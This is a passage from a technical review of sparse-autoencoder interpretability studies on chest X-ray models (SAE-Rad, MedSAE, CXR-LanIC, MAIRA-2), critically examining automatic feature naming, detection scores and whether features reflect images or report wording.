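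$$\lVert x - \hat{x}(h) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i g_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2 + \lVert x - \hat{x}(g) \rVert_2^2$$

The middle term is a penalty on *g*, so it doesn't directly shrink the strengths in *h*. It includes the length of each decoder column because the network could otherwise make the strengths tiny and the columns long. The last term requires *g* to rebuild the activation as well, which helps the network learn when a feature should switch on. The first term gives little guidance on this because the gate is a step function, so a small change in its weights usually doesn't change the output.

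Abdulaal and colleagues trained SAE-Rad on a single graphics card at an estimated cost of $3.25. After training, it activated 13.6 features per film on average, which explained 84.3% of the variance in the class tokens. An ungated design needed 15.7 features to explain 81.3%. The features don't capture the remaining variance, which could include information about a small or rare device.

Every feature was active on at least one film, so none was dead, but most are rare. If 13.6 of 49,152 features are active on each film, the average feature is active on about 66 of the training films. The typical feature is probably active on fewer, because a few common features must account for thousands of activations each. Some features could be active mainly on the films of a handful of people, since intensive-care patients may have a new film every day.

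### Names written from radiology reports

To name a feature, Abdulaal and colleagues took the ten films that activated it most and gave the written reports on those films, but not the films themselves, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model. They asked it for one specific description of what the reports had in common, joining several elements with "and" if necessary but never with "or". This method is called automatic naming, and it is the only practical option for a dictionary of this size.

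The paper prints one of Claude's answers in full. According to the notes in that answer, eight of the ten reports describe an enlarged heart shadow (Claude counted seven), five of those eight also describe a winding or calcified aorta, and two mention neither. Claude named the feature for an enlarged heart "in conjunction with thoracic aortic abnormalities", which fits only half of the films. Ten reports are too few to show whether the feature responds to large hearts, with aortic changes appearing alongside them because many of these patients are old, or to some other sign of age.

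Claude also had no reports from films that leave the feature inactive, so it couldn't tell whether a finding was unusually common among the ten reports. If a finding appears in 30% of all reports, about 15% of random samples of ten will contain five or more reports that mention it. Across 49,152 features, an irrelevant finding could therefore end up in about 7,400 names.

Omissions in radiology reports can also cause features to be misnamed. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* notes that reports often omit devices or barely mention them. If a feature responds to pacing wires, but the reports for the X-rays that activate it most strongly mainly describe fluid in the lungs, Claude will name the feature after the fluid.

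Radiologists also routinely record what they did not find. In the paper's example of input to the report-writing step, one feature is named for the absence of pneumothorax. So many reports contain "no pneumothorax" that nearly any feature for normal-looking lungs could receive this name.

A feature's name can even introduce a device's position into a report. One report by SAE-Rad describes a central venous catheter whose tip is well placed "in the superior vena cava or at the cavoatrial junction", which is where that vein meets the heart. A radiologist might also hedge like this, but a name taken from ten other films can only reflect where such tips usually lie. It would be the same if this patient's catheter were in the wrong place.

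### Which features the study shows

Abdulaal and colleagues show about a dozen features through the films that activate them most:

- **Devices:** pacemakers, deep brain stimulators, orthopaedic rods and screws, and right-sided jugular lines on films that also show sternotomy wires (the steel loops that close the breastbone after heart surgery)
- **Findings:** effusion on one side, an enlarged heart, opacities in both lungs, a spine curved to the right, and bowel obstruction
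- **Other properties of the film:** inverted black and white, piercings, and women's films without any abnormality

The most striking of these is the deep brain stimulator, which treats Parkinson's disease. Its battery usually sits under the skin near the collarbone, like a pacemaker's, but its wires run up the neck instead of into the heart. CheXpert would label both devices "support devices". If the two really have separate features, the dictionary reveals a distinction that a probe trained on CheXpert's labels could not.

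The galleries don't quite establish that, because they show only the films that activate each feature most strongly. The paper doesn't report what share of all pacemaker films activate the pacemaker feature, or whether some stimulators activate it weakly. It describes the four features in its main gallery as randomly selected monosemantic ones, so someone had judged them monosemantic before the random draw.

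Some of the descriptions probably did not come from the reports, because radiologists have little reason to write that a film is inverted and seldom state the patient's sex. From its reports alone, the feature for women without abnormalities would presumably be called "normal chest", so someone had to look at the films to see that they were all of women. This feature is consistent with the finding that a linear classifier can predict sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's embedding.

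### What SAE-Rad's report scores measure

SAE-Rad can also write reports. For a new film, it lists the active features by name with their relative strengths, and Claude turns the list into a paragraph of findings. Abdulaal and colleagues scored these paragraphs on the official MIMIC-CXR test set.

Their main measure is RadFact, which uses a language model to compare the generated report with the radiologist's, sentence by sentence. Precision is the share of generated sentences that the radiologist's report supports, recall is the share of the radiologist's sentences that the generated report supports, and F1 combines the two. The table also gives the average F1 for CheXpert's 14 labels, which software extracts from both reports, and BLEU-4, which measures only shared wording. The figures for the two MAIRA models come from those models' own papers.

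| System | RadFact F1 | F1 over 14 labels | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the nearest training film | 30.0 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 | 1.9 |
| MAIRA-1 | 47.8 | 38.6 | 14.2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 23.1 |

SAE-Rad roughly matches CheXagent, a model trained on 1.1 million scans, and clearly beats it on the 14 labels, but it remains well behind MAIRA-2. This is a good result for a method that never trains a language model on radiology, and it would be very unlikely if most of the feature names were wrong.

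The top row is the most informative comparison for the dictionary because that system uses the same embedding without any features. It finds the training film whose class token is closest to the new film's and copies its report. SAE-Rad scores 7.2 points higher, but the features may not account for the whole difference.

Part of the gain may come from text. Claude's prompt can include up to three of the patient's earlier reports and the reason for the examination. Copying the nearest report does not use this text. In a smaller test on 60 films, with an earlier version of the prompts, adding the reason for the examination raised F1 from 32.7 to 35.2, and adding the earlier reports as well raised it to 38.5.

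SAE-Rad also pools many more reports than the simple system, which copies from one film's report. Fourteen active features, each named from ten reports, draw on up to 140 training films. Claude can then discount errors, because it is instructed that some descriptions may be inaccurate and that it should follow the majority or the strongest features when they conflict. The study doesn't compare SAE-Rad with Claude's summaries of the reports from the 100 nearest films, a comparison that would show how much the dictionary adds to plain pooling.

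The same 60 films served to compare dictionaries of different sizes:

| Features | Variance explained | RadFact F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 24,576 | 79.2% | 29.5 |
| 49,152 | 84.3% | 33.8 |
| 98,304 | 90.9% | 32.2 |

The largest dictionary rebuilt the activations better than the smaller ones but didn't give the best reports. Versions with a weaker penalty had twice as many active features and rebuilt the activations even better, but their reports scored only about 30. Abdulaal and colleagues suggest that very fine features are hard to name because reports lack the necessary detail. With 60 films, the differences could be partly noise, but they suggest that high explained variance doesn't guarantee features a clinician could name.

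RadFact unfairly penalizes SAE-Rad for describing findings that are visible on the film but missing from the radiologist's report. In one example, SAE-Rad mentioned such a finding, a dialysis catheter, which RadFact would count as an error. The mention might have come from an active feature or from an earlier report on the same patient.

### The reader study

One radiologist in the third year of specialty training read 30 reports, one from each of three systems for each of ten films, without knowing which system had written them. The radiologist could keep, edit or delete each of the 165 sentences in the reports.

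| System | Sentences | Edited or deleted | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the nearest training film | 44 | 35 (80%) | 5 |
| CheXagent | 62 | 52 (84%) | 8 |
| SAE-Rad | 59 | 45 (76%) | 3 |

Abdulaal and colleagues emphasise that SAE-Rad had the fewest significant errors, but on ten films, a difference between three sentences and five or eight could easily be chance. The high rate of editing is harder to dismiss. The radiologist left only about a quarter of SAE-Rad's sentences unchanged, although most of the changes had no clinical importance.

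The study's main limitation as evidence about features is that the radiologist judged finished reports rather than individual features. The study did not check whether the feature called "pacemaker" was active on films with pacemakers, and a wrong sentence in a report could come from a bad feature, a bad name for the feature, or Claude's writing.

### The detection score

A more direct way to check a feature's name is to test whether it predicts when the feature is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced the detection score for this purpose in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. A judge model receives the name and a mix of examples that do and don't activate the feature. It classifies each example as fitting the name or not, and the score measures how well these classifications match the feature's actual activity. If half the examples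 activate the feature, random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

This test is stricter than looking at a gallery because it includes inactive examples. If a name is too broad, such as "abnormal lungs", the judge will mark many films on which the feature is inactive, and if it is too narrow, the judge will miss films on which the feature is active. The test is less strict about location, since the judge only has to decide whether an example as a whole fits.

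Working with text, Paulo and colleagues found that names written from only a feature's strongest examples described those examples well but often failed on the rest of the feature's range. When they drew examples from the whole range, some names became too vague to be useful. This observation applies directly to SAE-Rad, whose names come only from the ten strongest examples. The study reports no detection scores for those names.

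### MedSAE's features in MedCLIP

Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) used the detection score in *MedSAE*. They trained a plain ReLU autoencoder on the 512-number vectors that MedCLIP's image encoder outputs for CheXpert's training films. The dictionary has 8,192 features, but 30% are dead, which leaves about 5,700. It explains 98% of the variance with about 16 features active per film.

Before training, the team tested whether MedCLIP's embeddings are additive, an assumption behind using a dictionary. They pasted two films into opposite corners of a blank canvas and compared the collage's embedding with a weighted sum of the films' separate embeddings. The average cosine similarity over 100,000 pairs was 0.97. This is weaker support than it looks, because the encoder is a ResNet, which averages its last layer over the whole image. A collage's embedding should therefore land near the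 average of its parts however the network represents disease. Combining two films also differs from combining two findings in one chest.

The first test of the features themselves used CheXpert's labels. For each feature, the researchers computed the correlation ρ between its strength and each label *j*, turned the absolute values into shares that sum to 1, and took the entropy of those shares:

$$p_j = \frac{|\rho_j|}{\sum_k |\rho_k|}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

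A feature's entropy is 0 bits if it correlates with only one label and 3.81 bits if it correlates equally with all 14. A feature with a correlation of 0.4 with effusion and 0.1 with each of three other labels has an entropy of 1.66 bits.

The entropy of MedSAE's features averaged 2.25 bits, against 2.38 for the 512 raw numbers of the embedding. These averages are equivalent to a feature correlating equally with about 4.8 labels and a raw number with about 5.2. The gain is small, and Renzulli and colleagues had chosen this dictionary from several candidates because it had the lowest entropy on these same films. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of whether a feature responds to one concept. Even a perfect effusion feature would correlate with edema and heart size, since patients with effusions often have edema and enlarged hearts.

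For the detection test, the team used the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, and gave it the films themselves. It named each feature from the 15 films that activated the feature most and 15 from the middle of the feature's range, which should avoid some of the trouble with top examples. The same model then judged 30 random films that activated the feature and 30 that did not.

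Twenty-one features with distinct names scored 70% or more, and the best scored 82%. Only two of the embedding's raw numbers scored 70% or more. As a control, the researchers shuffled the names so that each feature was tested with another feature's name, and the scores fell. The control matters because a vague name might score well on almost any feature if sick patients' films activate most features. The drop shows that at least some names describe something specific to their own features.

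The comparison of 21 with two is much less persuasive, because there are far more features than raw numbers. Two out of 512 is 0.39%, and 21 out of about 5,700 live features is 0.37%. The distribution of scores is fairer evidence. A larger share of the features score at the high end, although Renzulli and colleagues say the overall shapes are similar. Even that comparison may favour the features, because any strength above one ten-millionth counted as activating. A raw number is above zero on a large share of films, often only slightly, so a random sample of those films will have little in common for anyone to name.

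Guessing could also account for some of the 21. A score of 70% means 42 correct answers out of 60. If MedGemma had guessed on every film for 5,700 features, about eight features would have reached that score. Guessing wouldn't produce the 82%, but it could produce some entries near the bottom of the list.

The 21 names describe fewer than 21 concepts. "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" and "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema" are separate entries, and four names are variations on a right-sided effusion. The feature with the best score is called "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema", which is an odd combination. Air under the skin makes conspicuous dark streaks on a film, so a judge could do well on this name by looking only for those streaks.

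A list of top features may also change if somebody repeats the test with other examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this for dictionaries of two language models. Detection was the most stable of the four scoring methods they compared, but when they drew a new random set of examples, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variance in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other. The ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from the next about as much as expected by chance, while the average score hardly changed. If X-ray features behave the same way, MedSAE's averages are more trustworthy than its list of 21.

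### Names that join a device and a disease

Four of MedSAE's 21 names mention a device, and all four combine it with a disease:

| Name | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Diffuse bilateral interstitial lung disease (ILD) with multiple lines of central venous access | 73% |
| Severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place | 73% |
| Cardiac device placement and associated pulmonary edema | 72% |
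| Diffuse bilateral pulmonary infiltrates with central line placement | 70% |

None of the 21 names refers to a device alone. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also has names that combine concepts in its dictionary for MAIRA-2, a report-writing model, so such names aren't unique to MedCLIP.

A feature name that combines several concepts could be accurate, because the feature responds to the combination, or the feature could respond to only one of them. The difference matters for diagnosis. If a feature named for edema actually responds to pacemakers, a model that relies on it could treat a pacemaker as evidence of edema.

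The naming procedure could easily produce joined names by itself. Patients with heart failure often have both a pacemaker and fluid in the lungs, so many films chosen for the pacemaker will also show edema. Clinicians make the same association. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) reproduces a list in which radiologists gave pacemakers and pleural effusion as secondary features of cardiomegaly. The prompts also encourage joined names. SAE-Rad's prompt specifies elements joined by "and", and MedSAE's detection prompt gives "Pulmonary edema and pleural effusions in a patient with a central line" as its example of a concept. MedGemma received that example only when judging, but it suggests what kind of name the researchers expected.

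The features themselves might also mix concepts, because the autoencoder's penalty on total feature strength favours a combined feature whenever two concepts appear together often enough to be worth a dictionary entry. Suppose a pacemaker and edema each have a direction of length 1, at right angles to each other, and a film shows both with strength 1. Two separate features have a total strength of 2, while a single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2, about 1.41. A dictionary with thousands of entries has room for a pacemaker feature, an edema feature and a combined one. The pacemaker feature could then be inactive on exactly those films that also show edema, and a researcher who looked only at that feature would wrongly conclude that the model fails to detect pacemakers in patients with heart failure.

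The detection score can't distinguish a feature that responds to two findings together from one that responds to only one of them. If the feature called "Cardiac device placement and associated pulmonary edema" responded only to devices, 14 of its 30 activating films might still show edema, and one of the 30 inactive films might show both. A judge that requires both findings would then classify 14 + 29 = 43 of the 60 films correctly, or 72%, which is the score this name actually received. A feature that responds to the combination could also score 72% if the judge often overlooked edema.

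Sorting films by both concepts would give an answer:

| Film shows | Device feature | Edema feature | Combined feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device and edema | active | active | active |
| Device only | active | inactive | inactive |
| Edema only | inactive | active | inactive |
| Neither | inactive | inactive | inactive |

The test depends on the two middle rows, and a gallery of top films may contain few examples of either. CheXpert has labels for edema and for support devices, so Renzulli and colleagues had most of what this test needs. A collection with finer labels, such as PadChest, would be better for pacemakers. Until someone runs the test, the joined names are poor evidence that MedCLIP itself merges devices with diseases, since the naming alone could have produced all four. SAE-Rad's pairing of jugular lines with sternotomy wires needs the same check, because patients who have just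 had heart surgery have both.

Knowing where on the film a feature is active would also help to interpret it. A pacemaker's box lies near the collarbone and edema lies in the lungs, but a dictionary of whole-image embeddings doesn't record location. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a dictionary of patch embeddings instead, so the active patches can be marked on the film.

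Another option is to choose names from a fixed list. *MedConcept* (2026), which studies three-dimensional scans, compares each feature's direction with the text embeddings of medical terms and picks the closest. If the list has no joined terms, the method can't produce joined names, but a feature that responds to a combination then gets a name for only half of it. A feature that represents nothing in particular also still gets a name. The method needs an encoder that puts images and text in a shared space, as MedCLIP does and RAD-DINO doesn't. Renzulli and colleagues decided against this approach for MedCLIP because a good medical vocabulary is hard to build.

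### CXR-LanIC and the features of a classifier

RAD-DINO and MedCLIP are general encoders, and many of the features in their embeddings may be unrelated to any diagnosis. In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) started from a diagnostic classifier instead. They put a small network on top of BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions from biomedical articles, and trained it on 205,845 MIMIC-CXR films to detect cardiomegaly, effusion, edema, consolidation and atelectasis. They kept all of each patient's films in the same split.

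The team analyzed this classifier with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts one set of activations from another instead of reconstructing its own input. Here, each transcoder had 15,000 features and could use only 32 at a time to predict the classifier's internal activations. The team trained 100 transcoders on slightly different samples of the data, which produced 1.5 million candidate features.

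The researchers then kept about 5,000 features. Each had to be active on 0.1% to 50% of the training films, and the ten films that activated it most strongly had to look alike, as did their reports. A manual review also favoured features relevant to the five findings. The final set contains 1,500 features for the lungs, 1,200 for anatomical structures, 800 for the heart, 600 for the pleura, 500 for artefacts and 400 for devices.

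These features have categories but no individual names yet. Tang and colleagues plan to have Claude 4.5 Sonnet name them from each feature's top films and reports, and to have radiologists check the explanations on 100 test cases. The paper does not report any measure, such as a detection score, of how well the 400 device features match actual devices.

For diagnosis, the team represents each film by its 15 to 30 strongest features and trains a logistic regression on them. A penalty on the weights leaves 20 to 50 features for each finding, so a reader can see which ones contributed to a prediction and look at the films that activate them most. The paper gives no accuracy score for this feature-based version. It calls the accuracy competitive, but the average it reports, 0.88, is for the original classifier. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because a program that always answers "no" scores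 0.88 for a finding present on 12% of films.

The transcoders' input is a more serious problem, because it combines BiomedCLIP's embedding of the film with its embedding of the film's own written report. The labels for the five findings come from the same reports, extracted by software that searches the text. A feature can therefore respond only to the word "effusion" in the report and not to anything on the film, and its ten top films will still all show effusions. A new film that needs a diagnosis also has no radiologist's report yet. Retraining the transcoders on the image embeddings alone would show how many of the 5,000 features still appear without the text.

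## Features in a model that writes radiology reports

CXR-LanIC's features may describe the report as much as the X-ray, because its transcoders received both. This problem is harder to avoid in a report-writing model, whose language model works on images and text together. Kenza Bouzid and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied one such model, MAIRA-2, in July 2025, in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary on its language model and had GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, name almost every feature without access to any X-rays. Some names are very specific, such as one for a catheter that ends in the middle of the superior vena cava, but fewer than 2% of the features have a name that predicts their activity well.

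### The activations inside MAIRA-2

MAIRA-2's language model, Vicuna 7B, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Patch tokens from up to three images come before the report text in its input. That text includes short sections on the technique and on the earlier examinations used for comparison. In one example from Bouzid and colleagues, 4,107 of the 4,348 tokens are image patches.

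The team studied the residual stream at layer 15, about halfway through the model. Information in Vicuna flows only forwards along the sequence, so the activation at a word can depend on the images and the text up to that word, but not on later words.

In SAE-Rad and MedSAE, each feature has one activation per film. In a model that writes reports, each feature has one activation per token, so it is active at a particular word in a report. Whether a film "activates the effusion feature" therefore depends on which token the researcher examines.

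To collect activations, the team ran MAIRA-2 on the 158,555 MIMIC-CXR examples from its own training. They supplied the radiologist's findings as text, so the model read finished reports instead of writing its own. They discarded the fixed wording of the prompt and kept only the last token of each image, which cut the example printed in the paper from 4,348 tokens to 176. Across all the examples, 34.7 million tokens remained for training.

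### A nested dictionary

A large dictionary tends to break general features into specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for pacemakers. A larger one can add a feature for pacemakers with two leads, so that a single feature represents both "pacemaker" and "two leads". The general pacemaker feature may then stay off whenever the specific one is on, which researchers call feature absorption.

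The Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is a design meant to prevent this. It divides the dictionary into nested groups, and each group has to rebuild the activation without help from the features outside it. With *d*ᵢ for the direction of feature *i*, *h*ᵢ for its strength and *b* for a constant offset, training minimises

$$\sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,L_{\mathrm{aux}}, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i\, d_i$$

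The set *M* contains the sizes of the nested groups. A small inner group has too few features to represent every kind of pacemaker separately, so it should learn a general pacemaker feature, and the outer groups can add the details. The last term, *L*aux, revives dead features by training those that have been inactive for 100,000 tokens to reconstruct the error that the other features leave.

Sparsity comes from a rule called BatchTopK rather than from a loss penalty on the strengths. Across each batch of 8,192 tokens, the rule keeps the largest 8,192 × 256 strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each token has 256 active features on average, but a complicated one can have more. The main dictionary has 16,384 features, four times the number of dimensions.

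The team mistakenly ran the groups in reverse order of size. The innermost group should have been the smallest, with 1,024 features, but it had 8,192, and the outer ones added 4,096, 2,048, 1,024 and 1,024. Having twice as many features in the inner group as the activation has dimensions puts little pressure on those features to stay general. Bouzid and colleagues disclose the error in an appendix and report that it appears to have made the features slightly less interpretable overall. Because of the error, the study isn't a fair test of how well nesting works in a radiology model.

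### How GPT-4o named the features

For each feature, GPT-4o received 50 examples, and the feature was active in half of them. The active examples came from the top tenth of the feature's range. Each example contained the text up to a token, the token in double brackets, the next 100 characters, and the feature's strength on a scale from 0 to 9. Where MAIRA-2 had received an image, GPT-4o received only the placeholder "<image>". GPT-4o's task was to give the shortest explanation that fitted the pattern.

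The team named 16,299 features this way, or 99.5% of the dictionary. They then ran the detection test on each name, with GPT-4o as the judge and 200 examples from other patients. Unlike MedSAE's judge, GPT-4o was given text instead of films.

Bouzid and colleagues report the result as an F1 score. Precision here is the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of active examples that the judge finds:

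$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Take 100 active and 100 inactive examples. These are the scores for four ways of answering:

| The judge answers "yes" to | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 active and 40 inactive examples | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Half of the examples, at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Four in five examples, at random | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
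| Every example | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The study treats 0.50 as random performance, which is right for a coin flip, but a judge that always answers "yes" would score 0.67 regardless of the feature. This matters because the study's judge leaned towards "yes", with higher recall than precision. A vague name such as "findings in a chest X-ray report" would encourage that bias.

### How many features have a good name

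Only 288 features, 1.8% of the dictionary, scored above 0.75, and about 7,500, or 46%, scored below 0.50. Roughly 8,500 scored in between, and those near 0.50 did no better than a name that fits everything would.

The 288 are unlikely to be chance results, because a judge guessing on 200 examples would almost never reach 0.75, however often it answered "yes". Their order is less certain, since van der Ben and colleagues found that rankings by detection score can change when new examples are drawn.

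The share is higher than MedSAE's, where about 0.37% of live features reached an accuracy of 70%. The thresholds are similar, because an F1 of 0.75 on a balanced set corresponds to an accuracy of 67–75% when recall is at least as high as precision. But the test was easier for MAIRA-2's features. The judge could look for words in a text, and the active examples used for scoring, like those used for naming, appear to have come from the top of each feature's activation range. MedSAE's judge had to find the concept on films drawn at random from all those that activated the feature. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a report-writing model has cleaner features than an encoder.

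The 288 well-named features explain little of any one activation. If they are active about as often as the average feature, they account for only four or five of the 256 features active at a typical token. The two most frequently active features that the study describes are also poorly explained. One is active on 99.3% of tokens and scores 0.40. The other is active on 86.8%, and its name, about detailed comparison with earlier images, scores 0.67, no better than always answering "yes".

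Some of the unnamed features probably respond to something a clinician would recognise. The researchers suggest that a naming model able to read X-rays, or inactive examples that closely resemble the active ones, might uncover more. A low score shows that the name failed, but the feature itself could still be good.

### What the names describe

Bouzid and colleagues list 74 named features that they considered for steering, which the next section covers. They took features with an F1 above 0.85 and added some that were active more often but scored lower. The list is therefore a selection of the best names, not a survey of all the features. The table gives a sample of the list, with some names shortened. The counts come from 500,000 random training tokens.

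| Name | F1 | Tokens on which active |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation of the hemidiaphragm | 0.97 | 159 |
| Surgical clips | 0.96 | 416 |
| Pigtail catheters, present or repositioned | 0.95 | 1,028 |
| Chest tube placement or removal | 0.94 | 1,365 |
| Plate-like or linear atelectasis | 0.94 | 533 |
| Scoliosis | 0.90 | 486 |
| The word "however" in findings | 0.88 | 660 |
| Aortic tortuosity or calcification | 0.86 | 11,796 |
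| Cardiomegaly | 0.86 | 4,444 |
| Findings notified by telephone | 0.86 | 999 |
| Pacemaker presence and description | 0.85 | 831 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.84 | 5,922 |
| Findings described without comparison to earlier images | 0.79 | 98,759 |

Many of the feature names are more specific than CheXpert's 14 labels. CheXpert has one label for atelectasis, but this dictionary has a feature for the thin, plate-like kind and another for collapse or clouding behind the heart. It also divides CheXpert's "support devices" label into separate features for chest tubes, pigtail catheters (thin drains with a curled end), pacemakers, endotracheal tubes, feeding tubes, and several types of line. These names are better evidence for separate device features than SAE-Rad's galleries, because each name also had to exclude examples on which its feature was inactive.

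Pneumothorax is a partial exception. None of the 74 names simply describes the presence of a pneumothorax. One describes changes or stability in pneumothorax over time (0.76), and another describes changes after the removal of a chest tube, "particularly pneumothorax assessment" (0.86). This combination makes clinical sense because doctors check for a pneumothorax after removing a chest tube. A feature for the presence of pneumothorax alone may exist outside the list. Still, the tube and the disease appear together in one name, as they do in MedSAE.

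Several features concern the form of the report. Besides "however" and the telephone call, there are features for "possible" or "possibly" and for the "N/A" that MAIRA-2 receives when no earlier images exist. The features about comparison are among the most active in the list. This fits MAIRA-2's task, since it must repeatedly select between "unchanged" and "normal" when writing a report. When Bannur and colleagues trained a version without the earlier study and the comparison section, about 75% of its reports still mentioned a comparison, close to the usual rate in this data. The full model had learned to detect when those inputs were missing, and it mentioned comparisons far less often in those cases.

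### Names about the position of a tip

The study groups 32 of the 74 names under medical devices, and about 20 of those mention position or placement. These come closest to describing where a tip lies:

| Name | F1 | Tokens on which active |
|---|---|---|
| Central line or catheter with a specific position, such as "mid SVC" | 0.92 | 420 |
| Precise distances of tubes from landmarks such as the carina | 0.90 | 665 |
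| PICC lines in the superior vena cava or atrium | 0.88 | 2,908 |
| Endotracheal tube position and monitoring devices | 0.87 | 4,912 |
| Tube placement and recommendations for adjustment | 0.87 | 762 |
| Pacemaker or defibrillator lead positions | 0.80 | 27,373 |

SVC stands for superior vena cava, the large vein above the heart, and a PICC is a long line that enters through the arm. So the dictionary covers more than the presence or removal of a device. But most of these names describe the topic of a sentence rather than a measurement. A feature that is active whenever the report gives a distance from the carina would respond the same way to "5 cm above the carina", which is correct for an endotracheal tube, and "1 cm above the carina", which is too low.

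Only the feature names that mention the vena cava or the atrium refer to actual locations, and both are usual positions. No name refers to a typical wrong position, such as an endotracheal tube in the right main bronchus. The closest are the name about recommended adjustments and a similar one that scores 0.85, because radiologists recommend moving a tube when it is misplaced. But a feature for that advice could depend on the words "should be withdrawn" rather than on the tube.

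A researcher could easily check whether the carina feature measures distance. MIMIC-CXR reports state many distances in centimetres, so the researcher could record the feature's strength just before each number and see whether it varies with the distance. The neighbouring features would need the same check, since position could be spread over several of them. There is some reason to expect a weak result, because a thoracic radiologist's review of 20 MAIRA-2 reports for Bannur and colleagues found, among other limitations, that the model was weaker on device characteristics.

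### Film or wording

The 34.7 million training tokens come from 158,555 examples, an average of about 219 per example. At most three of these are image tokens, one per image. Every example has a current frontal image, 60.6% also have a side view, and 64.2% have an earlier frontal image, for an average of 2.25 images. Image tokens are therefore only about 1% of the data, so there was little reason for many of the dictionary's features to represent them.

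Two features seem to mark only image tokens. GPT-4o named them after the "<image>" placeholder, with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.88. At 2.25 images per example, a random sample of 500,000 tokens should contain about 5,100 image tokens, and the two features are active on 5,185 and 5,661. These counts suggest that both features are active on nearly every image, whatever it shows. The documentation is inconsistent about whether the training data included image tokens. Microsoft Research's *Model Card for MAIRA-2-SAE* describes them as excluded, but features like these are very unlikely to have arisen if that were strictly true.

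The remaining 99% of tokens are text, much of it from the radiologist's findings. By the time the model reaches the end of "small left pleural effusion", it could represent an effusion without using the film at all. The previous report may have mentioned the effusion as well. A feature named for effusion could therefore be one of two things:

- a concept shared by image and text, active when the model detects fluid on the film and also when it reads about fluid
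- a feature of report wording, active on certain phrases whatever the film shows

A feature that is active on text tokens can still carry information about the image. After "There is a small", the model can only predict the next word well if the activation at "small" contains something about the image. GPT-4o named features slightly better when it saw the 100 characters after the token than when it saw none. MAIRA-2 computed the activation before reaching those characters, so a feature they help to explain may anticipate the text that follows. In a findings section, that text often depends on the image.

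Another of the team's experiments gives weak evidence that the features track wording rather than the image. The team added the radiologist's findings to each example as a substitute for the missing image, but the number of interpretable features did not rise. If many features tracked something on the film that the surrounding text left out, adding the findings should have made more of them interpretable. Bouzid and colleagues call the result surprising but note that the examples often already contained part of the findings.

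The scoring was also based on text. According to the judge's prompt, each name described a property "of the text", and some names refer to text explicitly, such as "Mentions and descriptions of atelectasis". A high F1 for that name is good evidence that the feature responds to text about atelectasis in reports, but it gives almost no information about whether atelectasis on a film would activate the feature.

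MAIRA-2 seems to rely heavily on its text inputs. Bannur and colleagues suspected that it uses the report sections as shortcuts instead of making full use of the extra images. Its F1 score for effusion fell from 71.4% to 64.7% when they withheld the side view and the technique section at test time. They withheld both at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing image alone.

Similar doubts apply to three other report-writing models. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. They collected activations while the models wrote their own reports, so the inputs did not include the radiologist's text. They identified features by their effect on errors in the reports and did not give them clinical names. For RadVLM, however, they examined the text around the strongest activations of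 12 features. Two were active in nearly all studies, on stock phrases for normal findings. Another was active in only 43 of 9,951 studies, mostly where the model had begun to repeat itself. Two more were most active on paired findings or on the lists of negative findings that end many reports.

Those 12 features are a poor sample for judging how visual a dictionary is. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose them because they affected errors, and a snippet of text can't reveal a visual cause. The dictionary was also trained on too little data, only 3,000 studies, and at the layers the team went on to use, 77–85% of RadVLM's 32,768 features were dead.

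### A test that would separate the two readings

The simplest test would use films that radiologists have labelled for effusion and give MAIRA-2 only the frontal image and the instruction, with the other sections marked as missing. A researcher would record the effusion feature's activation at the last image token and again at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The activation should be the same on films with and without fluid if the feature depends on wording alone, and higher on films with fluid if it represents a shared concept. The researcher could then compare the feature's AUROC with that of a linear probe trained at the same position.

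If the feature is inactive at these two positions, that doesn't quite prove that it represents wording, because the model might leave the information in the patch tokens and retrieve it only when a sentence requires it. The researcher should therefore also supply a neutral opening such as "In the pleural space there is" and measure the feature at the last word of that opening.

A second test would give MAIRA-2 films paired with text that contradicts them, first a clear film with a sentence about an effusion, then a film of an effusion with a sentence about clear lungs. A feature of wording would respond only in the first case, where the sentence mentions an effusion. A shared feature should respond in both cases, though perhaps less strongly than when film and text agree. A feature that responds only in the second case, where the film shows the effusion, would be more visual than either interpretation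 assumes.

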